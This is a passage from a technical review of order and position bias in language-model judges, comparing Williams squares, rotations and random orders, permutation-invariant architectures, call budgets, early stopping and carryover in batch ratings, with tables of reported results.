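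The researchers repeated the test with eight and ten options on 200 questions. The Williams square again left less variance than rotation, reversal pairs or random orders on every model. With ten options, rotation did worse than random orders on six of the seven models, though only narrowly on some. For Qwen3.8, rotation left 15.5%, random orders 9.7%, reversal pairs 6.1% and the Williams square 4.2%.

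The alternative seeds did slightly better still, leaving less variance than the standard Williams seed on five of the seven models with six options, and on all seven with eight and ten. A possible reason is that the zigzag seed puts consecutive numbers two slots apart (in 0 1 5 2 4 3, 1 and 2 stand on either side of 5), so the same candidates repeatedly appear at that distance from each other. The alternative seeds spread the pairs more evenly across distances. Yuan and Yuan proposed this explanation after seeing the results and haven't tested it separately.

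With six options, an audit by rotation captured 86% to 95% of the order variance on these models, compared with 91% to 98% for the Williams square. A clean result from rotation therefore doesn't prove that order has no effect.

### Five judges with four candidates

The same researchers had five of the models judge 500 items from RewardBench 2, where the judge picks the best of four answers. They ran all 24 orders on every item, so they could calculate the remaining variance exactly instead of estimating it. Four random orders would leave 21.7% of the variance for every judge.

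| Judge | Variance left: reversal pairs | Variance left: rotation | Variance left: Williams | Accuracy: one order | Accuracy: rotation | Accuracy: Williams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16.2% | 10.3% | 4.9% | 83.9% | 86.8% | 87.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 12.4% | 10.2% | 7.7% | 82.2% | 84.5% | 85.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.4% | 6.0% | 3.3% | 49.1% | 61.9% | 62.0% |
| Olmo-Hybrid-7B | 21.4% | 10.8% | 5.6% | 55.1% | 65.6% | 66.7% |
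| Olmo-3-7B | 13.0% | 8.7% | 5.0% | 42.8% | 51.6% | 52.6% |

The Williams square left the least variance for all five judges. It had the highest accuracy of the four-order designs for only two judges, Qwen3.8 and Olmo-3, and the differences between the good designs were small. For Llama, going from one order to four rotations added almost 13 points, and replacing the rotations with a Williams square added another 0.1.

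Llama's results also show that a more stable judge isn't necessarily more accurate. On the items where the order could change its pick, using the Williams square instead of rotation reduced changes in its pick between random numberings from 23.5% to 19.7%, but raised accuracy by only 0.06 points. For Qwen3.8, a similar reduction, from 12.0% to 8.7%, came with an accuracy gain of 3 points.

An evaluator who can run only two orders should probably use one order and its reverse. For all five judges, this pair gave more stable picks than an order and its rotation by one place. The picks were also more accurate for every judge except Olmo-Hybrid.

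These judges wrote no explanation, and the researchers calculated their verdicts from the probabilities of the permitted letters. Gemma-4 put on average only 30% of its probability on those letters, so its figures describe answers that it often wouldn't have given. The comparison of first-token and written verdicts showed that the two methods can produce very different order effects. Nobody has yet shown how much a Williams square helps with judges that reason before they choose.

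### The registered tests that failed

Before running the main experiments, Yuan and Yuan set eight tests with fixed pass marks and sealed the files with cryptographic hashes. The hashes help show that the predictions didn't change afterwards, but they can't prove to an outsider when the researchers wrote the predictions. Three tests passed and five failed.

The most important test the Williams square passed was closeness to the full average. With six options, it had to reduce the order error by at least 20% compared with both rotation and reversal pairs, on both Qwen3.8 and Gemma-4. It reduced the error by 40% to 61%.

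The other two passes are weaker than they look. In one, a small calibration sample was used to predict which of two designs would do better. All 13 predictions were right, but the researchers had declined to predict the other 71 comparisons. The simple rule that rotation beats random orders with four or six options would have been right in all 14 cases where it applied. In the other, the researchers predicted the number of options at which rotation would fall behind reversal pairs, and came within one step (two options) for five of the seven models. Always guessing eight options would have come that close for six.

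The first failed test was for accuracy. Across all seven models, the Williams square was 0.69 percentage points more accurate than rotation, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 1.36. The p-value was 0.027, but the test required one below 0.01. No single model showed a significant gain after correction for multiple tests. There may be a small improvement, but the study doesn't confirm one.

The second failure concerns why rotation did worse than reversal pairs on Qwen3.8 with six options. The researchers predicted that precedence cycles were the reason. This required rotation to have a larger error than reversal pairs before they subtracted the cycles, and a smaller one afterward. Both differences had the predicted sign, but the corrected p-value was 0.146. This result doesn't affect the proof that rotation preserves cycles, because the test was of whether the cycles in a real model are large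 enough to determine which design has the lower error.

Yuan and Yuan provide better evidence, though not from a registered test, that precedence cycles explain why the Williams square has less error than rotation. For three models, they ran all 720 orders on 192 questions. The variance in precedence cycles was 107%, 139% and 109% of the difference between the two designs' errors. These figures exceed 100% because the Williams square leaves slightly more error from some other patterns than rotation does, which offsets part of its advantage.

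The third failed test met only one of its two requirements. As required, the Williams square brought all three judges' averaged probabilities closer to the correct answers than reversal pairs did. But precedence effects measured with one judge prompt did not predict order effects with another prompt better than a measure of total order variance did (p = 0.88). An evaluator who changes the judge prompt should therefore measure its order effects again.

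The last two failures involved forecasts from the calibration sample. The forecasts ranked the designs' remaining variance poorly, with a correlation of 0.19, compared with 0.33 for a baseline that used only the number of options. Removing precedence cycles from the rule for predicting the better design was also expected to make it less accurate, but both versions were right in all eight cases they had in common. An evaluator can't reliably choose a design from a small trial run, but that matters less when the Williams square requires no more orders than rotation.

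### Odd numbers of candidates

Slot balance requires the number of orders to be a multiple of K, since each candidate must appear in each of the K slots equally often. Reversal balance requires an even number, because every order must be paired with its reverse. The smallest number that meets both requirements is K when K is even and 2K when K is odd, so five candidates need 10 orders and seven need 14. Three candidates need six, which is every possible order.

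Reversal isn't the only way to remove precedence cycles, but every method needs an even number of orders. With five orders, for example, one candidate can't come before another in exactly half of them. For any three candidates, these imbalances always leave part of the cycle in the average.

Yuan and Yuan recommend running the K rotations and their reverses when K is odd. For five candidates, these ten orders balance the slots and cancel precedence cycles, but they always put the same candidates next to each other. The ten-order Williams square avoids this. It starts with the order 0, 1, 4, 2, 3, repeatedly adds 1 modulo 5 to make five orders, and then includes the reverse of each, so that each candidate directly follows every other exactly twice. The experiments covered only even numbers of candidates, so it is unknown how much the better balance helps with five or seven.

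### Models built to ignore order

Averaging leaves the judge unchanged and estimates its mean verdict over the possible orders. An evaluator can instead change the model so that order can't affect its output. This needs only one run per item, but it produces a different judge, whose accuracy the evaluator has to measure again.

In *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trace position bias in ordinary language models to causal attention, which lets each token draw only on the tokens before it, and position encoding, which marks each token's position. Removing the position encoding isn't enough to eliminate the bias, because a model can still infer the order from causal attention.

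*Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) changes both. It numbers the tokens of every option from the same starting position, so that no option comes first, and it stops the options from attending to each other. The text after the options can still attend to all of them. Because the options share position numbers, without the second change the model couldn't tell a speaker who called Paris great and London awful from one who said the opposite. Egressy and Stühmer prove that rearranging the options only rearranges the model's internal representations of them, so the final output stays the same.

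The Set-LLM paper fine-tuned five small models on four multiple-choice benchmarks. On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, an ordinary fine-tuned Gemma 2B averaged 55.2% accuracy over all orders, but it answered only 23.7% of questions correctly in every order. Set-LLM scored 57.8% on both measures, or 65.0% after extra training on instructions. With one run per question, Set-LLM beat a majority vote across orders in 16 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark. The vote used every order for questions with up to four options, and 24 of the 120 possible orders for questions with five.

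The method has limits for judging. The options can't carry labels such as A and B, because labels would bring the order back in, so a judge that has to name "Response B" would need another way to answer. The model also processes each candidate without access to the others, so it can compare them only when processing the text that follows them. Egressy and Stühmer tested only multiple-choice questions with short options, and they needed 32-bit arithmetic to keep rounding differences from breaking the exact invariance.

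PINE, the method of Wang and colleagues, needs no training and lets the candidates attend to each other. Within each candidate, tokens still attend only to earlier tokens. While the model processes one candidate, PINE treats that candidate as the last in the list and arranges the others by how much attention they receive, with the highest nearest. PINE doesn't use the original order, so that order can't affect the result. On RewardBench's reasoning pairs, PINE raised judges' accuracy by 8 to 10 percentage points, enough for Llama 3 70B to outscore the versions of GPT-4 and GPT-4o available in 2024.

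Yuan and Yuan had less success with their own version of PINE. On the six-option questions, it reduced Gemma-4's accuracy from 70.3% to 63.4% and Llama's from 38.9% to 31.8%, and renumbering the options still changed 32% to 60% of the answers. The lettering probably caused those changes, because when two options trade places, "A" labels a different text and the model no longer receives the same blocks in a new order. When judging four answers, Gemma-4 gained 2 points from the same method and Llama lost 3. Yuan and Yuan didn't check their version against the original implementation, so these results aren't strong evidence against PINE itself.

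PINE also works only on models that use standard attention throughout. It can't be applied to four of the seven models in the study because they combine attention with recurrent layers, which process text sequentially. Both methods need access to the model's internals, so an evaluator who can use a judge only through a commercial interface still has to average over orders.

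## How many orders are enough, and does exact balance beat random shuffling?

Most of the benefit of reordering comes from the first three to five orders. Exact balance removes order effects that random shuffling only reduces gradually as orders are added, so its advantage is largest with a handful of orders and small by ten.

### A budget for judge calls

Suppose a judge scores one model's answers to *M* questions. For each answer, the evaluator draws *K* random orders of the material in the prompt and calls the judge *R* times with each order. The average score varies for three reasons: the questions differ (variance $\sigma_I^2$), reordering changes the score of the same answer ($\sigma_O^2$), and repeated calls with the same prompt return different scores ($\sigma_C^2$).

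$$\text{Var} = \frac{\sigma_I^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma_O^2}{MK} + \frac{\sigma_C^2}{MKR}$$

New questions reduce all three terms, new orders reduce the last two, and repeats reduce only the last.

Suppose the three standard deviations on a 100-point scale are 10, 6 and 4 points, so the variances are 100, 36 and 16. The evaluator has scored 100 answers once each and can pay for 100 more calls.

| Use of the extra 100 calls | Standard error, all questions of this kind | Standard error, these 100 questions only |
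|---|---|---|
| None | 1.23 | 0.72 |
| 100 new questions | 0.87 | not applicable |
| A second random order | 1.12 | 0.51 |
| A second order that cancels the order effect | 1.04 | 0.28 |
| A repeat in the same order | 1.20 | 0.66 |

New questions are the best choice here because questions vary more than orders do. If reordering had a standard deviation of 12 points instead of 6, a cancelling order would give a standard error of 1.04 and new questions would give 1.14. The better choice changes when the two standard deviations are equal, the same condition that gave the earlier 24-point threshold for swapping. A new order is the best choice if the evaluator cares only about a fixed set of questions, or about each verdict separately, as in best-of-N selection.

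In this example, repeating an order is never better than trying a new one, because a call in a new order also samples the noise again. Repeats become useful once every order has been used, which takes two calls for a pair of answers.

The formula assumes random orders. If every comparison runs in the same order, adding questions doesn't reduce the part of the order effect that the comparisons share. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) compared 12 systems with a fixed baseline in both orders. Appearing first raised a system's win rate by 8.6 percentage points on average, but the effect varied between systems, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points and a maximum of 25. A fixed order would therefore favour some systems over others.

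The formula also leaves out the choice of judge. A judge that consistently prefers one system's style will also prefer it on new questions. Anand estimated that, with both orders and one judge, going from 500 questions to 805 would lower the smallest detectable difference in win rates only from 10.1 points to 9.8, while adding a second judge would lower it to about 7.

### When repeats are worth paying for

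The value of repeating a call depends heavily on temperature. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often two calls on the same item disagree and divided that probability among its causes. For Qwen3.6-27B at a temperature of 1, call noise contributed 0.354 and the order effect 0.055. At a temperature of 0, call noise fell to 0.006 but the order effect rose to 0.178.

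We can use these components to work out what a second call would achieve. If we ignore the effects of prompt wording, the squared error of a single call relative to the judge's own average over both orders is the sum of the two numbers.

| Calls | Error at temperature 1 | Error at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| One call | 0.41 | 0.184 |
| Two calls, same order | 0.23 | 0.181 |
| Two calls, both orders | 0.18 | 0.003 |

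At a temperature of zero, repeating the prompt is almost worthless for this judge, while reversing the order removes nearly all the error.

Repeats are even less necessary for averages over many questions. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, compared ways of allocating a fixed number of calls on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a plan that used a small pilot to choose between new questions, new prompt wordings and repeats. Repeats matter more for individual verdicts. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, reran GPT-4.1 as a judge on 500 prompts at a temperature of zero. The overall score moved by about one point, but the outcome changed on 21.2% of the prompts.

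An audit still needs some repeats to measure the noise itself, because noise distorts estimates of order effects. Wei, He and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Evaluation of LLM-as-a-Judge in LLM Alignment Tasks*, give a correction. If noise flips a verdict with probability *q*, the judge's accuracy without noise is

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{observed accuracy} - q}{1-2q}$$

With a *q* of 0.1 in both orders, an observed accuracy gap of 16 points between the orders implies a real gap of 20.

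Each repeat has to be a new call to the model. In Anand's study, the service that passed requests to the models stored earlier responses, and 99.8% of the repeats initially came back as exact copies. Anyone who missed this would have concluded that the judges had no noise.

### Why the advantage of balance shrinks

For a single item, averaging over *K* random orders leaves an order variance of about $\sigma_O^2/K$. A perfectly balanced set would leave none, so balance can reduce the variance by at most that amount. In the example, that is 18 squared points with two orders and 3.6 with ten.

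Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, prove the corresponding result for rotating judges instead of orders. With *n* questions and *B* new answers to each, every answer scored by one judge, the variances (apart from differences between questions) are

$$V_{\text{random}} = \frac{\sigma_\beta^2+\sigma_\gamma^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{nB} \qquad\qquad V_{\text{balanced}} = \frac{\sigma_\beta^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{nB}$$

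Here $\sigma_\beta^2$ comes from differences between the answers, $\sigma_\gamma^2$ from some judges being stricter than others, and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ from the remaining noise. Using each judge equally often removes $\sigma_\gamma^2$, and the difference shrinks in proportion to 1/*B*. With five calls per question on MT-Bench, this balancing cut the variance by about 27% to 40%.

Zhu and colleagues also balance across questions when each question gets only one call. An evaluator can balance orders the same way, without extra calls, by showing a random half of the pairs in one order and the other half in the reverse order. This doesn't remove the part of the order effect that is specific to each pair.

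Agreement with human ratings is an insensitive measure of these gains. Suppose the judge in the example would correlate at 0.45 with human ratings without order effects or noise. With two orders per item, the correlation would be 0.40 for random orders and 0.43 for balanced ones. With ten, it would be 0.439 and 0.446, a difference that few studies could detect.

### Ten orders of a rubric

Xu and colleagues compared balanced and random orders in a study of judges that pick a score from a list. They tested six open-weight judges on four datasets, two of which, HANNA (short stories) and SummEval (summaries), had human ratings. Each judge scored every item ten times in each condition, at a temperature of zero. The balanced condition used the five rotations of a five-point rubric and the reverse of each, the random condition used ten random orders, and the fixed condition repeated the usual order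 ten times.

The table shows how often each judge chose the first and last options on SummEval, and the differences in correlation with human ratings. An unbiased judge would choose each of these two options 20% of the time.

| Judge | First / last option chosen | Balanced − fixed, HANNA | Balanced − fixed, SummEval | Balanced − random, HANNA | Balanced − random, SummEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
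| GPT-OSS-20B | 28% / 17% | +0.075 | +0.083 | +0.009 | +0.009 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20% / 21% | +0.021 | +0.018 | +0.014 | −0.002 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21% / 24% | −0.009 | +0.050 | 0.000 | −0.008 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18% / 23% | +0.076 | +0.011 | −0.006 | +0.007 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 22% / 24% | −0.004 | +0.035 | −0.006 | +0.001 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 12% / 31% | +0.070 | +0.027 | +0.009 | +0.015 |

Balanced orders were statistically indistinguishable from random ones in 10 of the 12 comparisons and slightly better in the other two. Balanced orders beat the fixed order in eight of 12 comparisons and were never detectably worse.

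Some of the gain over the fixed order may come from finer-grained scores rather than from removing bias. At a temperature of zero, ten readings in the same order give nearly the same whole-number score, while readings in different orders can vary and average to a value between whole numbers. Xu and colleagues saw such an effect when they raised the temperature for Qwen3.5-9B. Its correlation on HANNA rose from 0.22 to 0.31, although its position bias stayed the same.

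On average across subsets of the balanced orders, three orders gave 70% of the improvement that ten gave, and five gave 87%. Repeating the fixed order ten times gave 8%.

Xu and colleagues used the balanced set that Yuan and Yuan recommend for an odd number of options, so a weak design doesn't explain the near tie at ten orders. Their results for fewer orders are much weaker evidence about balance, because they averaged over every possible subset of the ten orders, and most subsets are unbalanced. Of the 252 possible sets of five, only the set of five rotations and the set of five reversed rotations put each score in each slot once. Any mixture fails because a rotation and a reversed rotation always share one score in the same slot. The study therefore doesn't show whether five carefully chosen orders would beat five random ones, as Williams squares did in Yuan and Yuan's tests.

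Other remedies reduced the position preference less. Telling the judge to ignore the order of the options left it at 99% of its usual strength, and asking for a step-by-step check left it at 92%. Adding worked reference points for both ends of the scale reduced it to 66%. Changing the number of options didn't remove it either, although five of the six judges were least biased with three or five options rather than two or nine.

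The top-scoring answer can change on many prompts even when correlation differs only slightly. On the three datasets with four candidates per prompt, switching from the fixed order to the balanced set changed the top-scoring answer on 15% to 41% of prompts. Even GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge, changed its top answer on 21% to 38%. Some of these changes may be broken ties, since four answers scored in whole numbers out of five will often share the top score. They still matter for best-of-N selection, because the user receives a different answer.

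### The order of the criteria

Xu and colleagues also had judges mark several criteria in one prompt, six for HANNA and four for SummEval. They rotated and reversed the list of criteria and tested whether each criterion's mark depended on its position, which it did in 58 of 60 tests. The gap between a criterion's marks in its best and worst positions averaged 0.21 to 0.53 points on a five-point scale, depending on the judge and dataset, and the largest gap was 0.80. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, marked a story's engagement 0.52 points above its average when that criterion came first and 0.25 below when it came fourth.

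Balanced orders of the criteria produced better agreement with human ratings than a fixed order in six of 12 comparisons. Agreement under balanced and random orders differed by at most 0.02, so for the rubrics and criteria in this study, a few random shuffles would have been enough for anyone interested only in average agreement.

### Stopping when the orders agree

Making the same number of calls for every item wastes calls on easy ones. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, a majority vote needed 11 votes on average to have a 95% chance of matching the 50-vote verdict. But GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict every time on eight of the 29 questions, while on another eight, more than 20% of its votes went against the majority.

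*Adaptive Repetition for Mitigating Position Bias in LLM-Based Ranking* (Vardasbi, Penha and colleagues, 2025) describes a stopping rule developed at Spotify. The judge compares two items in both orders, and repeats this until one item has more votes or the judge has made 24 calls. Unless the judge calls a tie, each pair of calls adds either two votes for one item or one for each, so the rule amounts to accepting the first pair whose verdicts agree.

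They tested three unnamed models on pairs of search results and of chatbot answers. The rule matched the accuracy of a majority vote over 24 calls while using 81% fewer calls. A second version asks the judge for its confidence and stops sooner on pairs likely to end in a tie. It used 87% fewer calls but was slightly less accurate. But few evaluators make 24 calls per pair. An ordinary swap takes two calls, while the first version averaged 3.1 to 9.4, depending on the model and task.

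The rule works because, at the temperature of 0.1 used in these tests, all but 0.7% to 6.3% of pairs had at least one order in which the judge gave the same verdict all 12 times. If one order always favours A and the other varies, verdicts from the two orders can agree only on A.

This assumption fails for a noisier judge. In the earlier swap example, A is the better answer and wins 82% of the time in one order and 33% in the other. Using the first swap in which both orders agree picks B 31% of the time. A majority of 24 votes picks B 14% of the time and ties 13% of the time.

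### Inference after early stopping

Stopping early also distorts statistics calculated from the recorded votes. In the same example, A's average chance of winning over the two orders is 57.5%. If the evaluator stops at the first agreeing swap and calculates A's share of the votes for each pair, the expected share is 61.5%, because the process always ends on two votes for the same answer. Pooling the votes from all pairs gives difficult pairs more weight, because they receive more calls. Measures of order effects are distorted most, because almost every pair ends in agreement. An auditor can avoid these distortions by calculating win rates and reversal rates from the first swap alone, since every pair receives one.

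Deciding after each batch of items whether to continue can also raise the false-positive rate. Someone who tests for a difference at the 5% level after each of five equal batches, and stops at the first significant result, has about a 14% chance of a false positive. Anytime-valid tests prevent this. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) defines them as tests whose false-positive rate stays within the chosen limit no matter when the evaluator stops.

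Bayesian methods are another option. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) explains that the stopping rule doesn't invalidate the posterior distribution, because the posterior depends only on the data and the prior. But Bayesian methods don't hold the long-run false positive rate at 5%, and they may be less valid if the model changes during the evaluation or the evaluator picks items based on earlier results. With any of these methods, a rerun may stop at a different point, which *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) lists as a threat to reproducibility. The evaluator should fix the stopping rule in advance and report it with the number of calls each item received.

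## What changes when a judge scores many items in one prompt?

A judge that reads a whole batch of items in one prompt, such as 30 grant proposals, can rate every one instead of picking a winner. The model generates the ratings one after another, with the earlier ones in its context, so they can influence the later ones (carryover). Shuffling the items and averaging each item's ratings usually works for finding the best item, but it can mislead an evaluator who is comparing two groups.

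### Carryover in three judges

In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, Li and Ding (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 30 research proposals in 200 batches. Each batch contained all 30 proposals in a new random order, and the judge accepted or rejected them in turn. All three judges saw the same 200 orders, and each produced 6,000 ratings.

Gemini accepted 73.0% of the proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance, a gap of 6.4 points (95% interval 3.9 to 8.9). Part of this gap would appear even without carryover, because each proposal occurs once per batch and so the proposals left after an accepted one are slightly weaker on average. With 30 proposals, this can explain at most 1/29, or 3.4 points. Differences between batches shrink the gap, because acceptances tend to follow acceptances in a lenient batch. The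 analyst has to allow for both effects to measure carryover properly.

People who decide cases show a similar pattern. *Mislearning from Censored Data* (2018) describes evidence that even very experienced decision-makers tend to alternate between two verdicts when cases arrive in random order, and attributes this to the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of one outcome makes the other more likely. Li and Ding don't try to explain why AI judges show their pattern.

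### The sequential rating model

Li and Ding describe the log-odds that the judge accepts item *v* in place *j* of batch *t* as a sum of four parts:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{accept})}{1-P(\text{accept})} = \theta_v + \left(\beta_1 Y_{j-1} + \dots + \beta_K Y_{j-K}\right) + \gamma F_j + u_t$$

- $\theta_v$ is the quality of the item, as this judge rates it.
- $Y_{j-1}$ is 1 if the judge accepted the previous item and 0 if it rejected it, so $\beta_1$ is the change in log-odds after an acceptance. The other β terms do the same for items further back.
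- $F_j$ is 1 for the first item in the batch and 0 for the rest. The first item has no predecessor, so γ compares it with an item that follows only rejections.
- $u_t$ is the severity of the batch, which raises or lowers all its ratings together. It varies randomly around zero.

Based on the data, the analysis includes one earlier rating for Gemini and three for each of the other two judges. The previous rating had a negative effect for all three judges, but the effect of being first in the batch differed. The table shows what the estimates imply for a proposal with a quality of 1 in a batch of average severity, ignoring ratings more than one place back.

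| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a previous acceptance, $\beta_1$ | −0.53 | −1.06 |
| First-place effect, γ | −0.53 | +1.88 |
| Accepted after a rejection | 73% | 73% |
| Accepted after an acceptance | 62% | 49% |
| Accepted in first place | 62% | 95% |

Batch severity can matter as much as carryover. For GPT-5.4-mini, severity had a standard deviation of about 1.1, so a batch one standard deviation harsher than average would cut the same proposal's chance from 73% to 48%.

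The effects also interact along the list. With six equally good items and Claude's estimates, the expected acceptance rate is 91% for the first item, 42% for the second and between 51% and 54% for the rest. The second item's rate is low because it nearly always follows an acceptance. With Gemini's estimates, the rate is 66% for the first item and 69% to 70% for the rest.

To test the model, Li and Ding collected 100 new batches and simulated 500 data sets from each judge's fitted model under the same orders. For each judge, they checked how often each of the four possible pairs of verdicts occurred one, two and three places apart, which gave 12 quantities. The 95% prediction intervals covered 34 of the 36 quantities. Both misses were for GPT-5.4-mini, in how often a rejection was followed by an acceptance two and three places later. The intervals were only 1.3 to 5.5 percentage points wide,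 so vague predictions don't explain the good coverage. However, the quantities aren't independent, since the four frequencies at each distance add up to 100%. The new batches also contained the same 30 proposals in new orders, so the check doesn't show whether the model would fit other material.

### Finding the best item

An evaluator can shuffle the batch many times and pick the item with the highest acceptance rate. In the long run, every item appears first equally often and follows each of the others equally often, so better items get higher acceptance rates even though carryover distorts each rating.

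The one asymmetry is that an item can't follow itself, so the best item has slightly weaker predecessors than the others do. Li and Ding prove that averaging eventually finds the best of *V* items if its expected acceptance rate, ignoring this asymmetry, leads by more than

$$\frac{|\beta_1|}{V\left(1-\tanh(|\beta_1|/4)\right)^2}$$

The proof covers judges influenced only by the previous rating. With Gemini's estimate, the required lead is 2.3 percentage points for 30 items and 12 points for six. This requirement is probably stricter than necessary, because the items before the best one are weaker and so are accepted less often, which helps the best item when carryover is negative.

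A Williams square has the same expected result as random shuffling but removes chance variation in which items go first and which item each one follows. Li and Ding used the estimates for Gemini and Claude to simulate batches of six items, each with one item better than the rest. They reduced the quality gap as the number of batches grew to keep the task about equally hard. Guessing would find the best item 16.7% of the time.

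| Simulated judge | Batches | Random orders, averaged | Williams square, averaged | Random orders, fitted model | Williams square, fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 6 | 44.6% | 44.1% | 44.4% | 44.5% |
| Gemini | 12 | 47.8% | 47.7% | 47.8% | 48.2% |
| Gemini | 18 | 49.8% | 49.3% | 49.8% | 49.5% |
| Claude | 6 | 46.7% | 47.9% | 49.6% | 49.0% |
| Claude | 12 | 48.0% | 49.9% | 51.3% | 51.5% |
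| Claude | 18 | 48.1% | 51.2% | 50.9% | 52.3% |

Balancing the orders made averaging 1.2 to 3.1 points more accurate for the simulated Claude. It didn't help for the simulated Gemini, whose penalty for the first place is close to the average penalty from carryover, so no place has much of an advantage. Fitting the sequential model to randomly ordered batches did better than averaging over a Williams square when there were six or 12 batches, and about as well when there were 18.

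The gain would also shrink in larger batches. Most of the unevenness is in the first position, which is one of six here but would be one of 30 for the proposals. A Williams square is still worth using for a small batch because it requires nothing extra, but these results suggest the gain would be small.

### Comparing two groups

Evaluators often want to know which of two methods produces better items on average. If they compare the average acceptance rate of each method's items, they can mistake a difference in spread for a difference in average quality.

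Suppose one method produces uneven work and the other produces steady work. Each group below has two items, and acceptance depends only on quality through the logistic curve, with no order effects.

| Method | Item qualities | Average quality | Acceptance rates | Average acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven | 3 and −1 | 1 | 95% and 27% | 61% |
| Steady | 1 and 1 | 1 | 73% and 73% | 73% |
| Uneven, harder task | 1 and −3 | −1 | 73% and 5% | 39% |
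| Steady, harder task | −1 and −1 | −1 | 27% and 27% | 27% |

The two methods have the same average quality on each task, but the steady one appears 12 points better on the first task and 12 points worse on the harder one. This happens because the curve relating quality to acceptance rate flattens near 0% and 100%. Raising an item's quality from 1 to 3 adds only 22 points to its acceptance rate, while lowering it from 1 to −1 subtracts 46, so the uneven method looks worse on the first task. The uneven method benefits on the harder task because the curve flattens near 0%.

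For groups with the same average quality μ and symmetrical spreads, Li and Ding show that the false difference is approximately

$$\frac{1}{2}\,\pi''(\mu)\left(s_A^2 - s_B^2\right)$$

Here π(θ) is the acceptance rate of an item of quality θ, averaged over the circumstances in which it appears, and π″ is its second derivative. The variances of quality within the groups are $s_A^2$ and $s_B^2$. If the uneven method's qualities were 2 and 0 instead of 3 and −1, the formula would give −4.5 points, close to the exact value of −4.1.

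Whether this counts as an error depends on the goal. Li and Ding define a group's quality as its average on the log-odds scale. A funder who wants to know which method will get more proposals accepted by this judge should compare acceptance rates, and on the first task the steady method does have the higher rate. It would be a mistake to report that difference in acceptance rates as a difference in average quality.

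### False positives that grow with the budget

Li and Ding simulated 30 items in two groups of 15. Both groups had an average quality of −0.5, but one had a standard deviation of 1.27 and the other 0.11. Because the averages were equal, a test at the 5% level should find a difference in about 5% of simulations. The ordinary test on acceptance rates found a difference in 18.1% of simulations with 30 batches and 54.9% with 150. The test has a fixed bias, but its standard error shrinks as batches are added, so more batches make the wrong conclusion more likely. With 150 batches, the more varied group had the higher acceptance rate 98.1% of the time.

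The alternative is to fit the sequential model and compare the groups' average values of θ. A Wald test, which divides the estimated difference by its standard error, had a false-positive rate between 3.8% and 5.5% at every budget. When the groups really differed by 0.4 and had equal spreads, the model had about the same power as the ordinary test. All the tests had roughly 76% to 78% power with 30 batches and above 99.7% with 90 or more.

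The model still gave useful results in another simulation, where the last three ratings influenced the judge but the fitted model included only one. The bootstrap test, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling batches, had a false-positive rate of 24.5% with 30 batches and 5.5% with 150, so 30 batches are too few for it. Over the same increase in batches, the ordinary test's false-positive rate rose from 26.0% to 70.5%.

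Balancing the order of items can't correct the averages. The four-item example has no order effects, and the false difference still appears. When Li and Ding replaced random shuffling with a Williams square in the main simulation, averaging favoured the more varied group in 98.5% of runs with 150 batches, almost the same as with random shuffling.

A Williams square also makes the bootstrap harder to use. The bootstrap draws batches from the data with replacement and recalculates the result each time, which works when the evaluator shuffled each batch independently. But the rows of a Williams square balance each other only as a set. A resample that repeats some rows and omits others loses that balance, which adds variation that the real design excluded. Resampling whole squares avoids this, but with 30 items each square takes 30 batches, so 150 batches make only five squares. Li and Ding say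 a usable test requires at least 600 batches.

### An application with a human reference

Li and Ding also compared averages with their model on a real question. Two statistical methods, GNC-lasso and the ordinary graphical lasso, had each selected 25 links between terms in statistics papers, such as "empirical" and "likelihood". Ten links were the same. In 160 shuffled batches, the judges rated whether each of the other 30 was a meaningful association. An earlier human assessment had favoured GNC-lasso, so a positive difference, meaning one in favour of GNC-lasso, agrees with it.

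| Judge | Difference in acceptance rate | Result from averages | Difference in log-odds | Result from the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | +9.2 points | GNC-lasso better | +2.30 | GNC-lasso better |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.7 points | Not significant | +1.16 | GNC-lasso better |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −3.8 points | Ordinary method better | −0.18 | Not significant |

The model agreed with the human assessment for two judges and contradicted it for none, while averaging gave a confident result in the opposite direction for Gemini. The human assessment isn't independent, though, because it comes from the 2020 paper in which Li and others introduced GNC-lasso. The log-odds differences also depend partly on a prior distribution, which Li and Ding added to pull extreme values towards the middle. They added it because Gemini gave 60% of the links the same verdict every time, and unanimous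 verdicts alone can't give a finite estimate of a link's quality. An evaluator with many unanimous items should try more than one prior, since a different one could change the averages.

### Scoring each item in a fresh call

A fresh call for each item removes carryover but not the bias from averaging acceptance rates, which needs neither carryover nor a shared prompt.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, had Grok-4.1-Fast grade 50 student reports both in fresh sessions and in one conversation that kept all the previous grading. The history shifted the grades significantly and changed the ranking. The intraclass correlation between the two approaches, where 1 means perfect consistency, was 0.37 with the reports in one order and 0.51 in the other. Repeated fresh runs on a larger set of reports had correlations of at least 0.67. Fresh sessions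 put 42% of the reports that humans had marked low into the bottom fifth, compared with 33% and 25% for the two orders with history. Those percentages apparently correspond to five, four and three reports out of 12, so the study is much better evidence that history changes grades than that it makes them worse.

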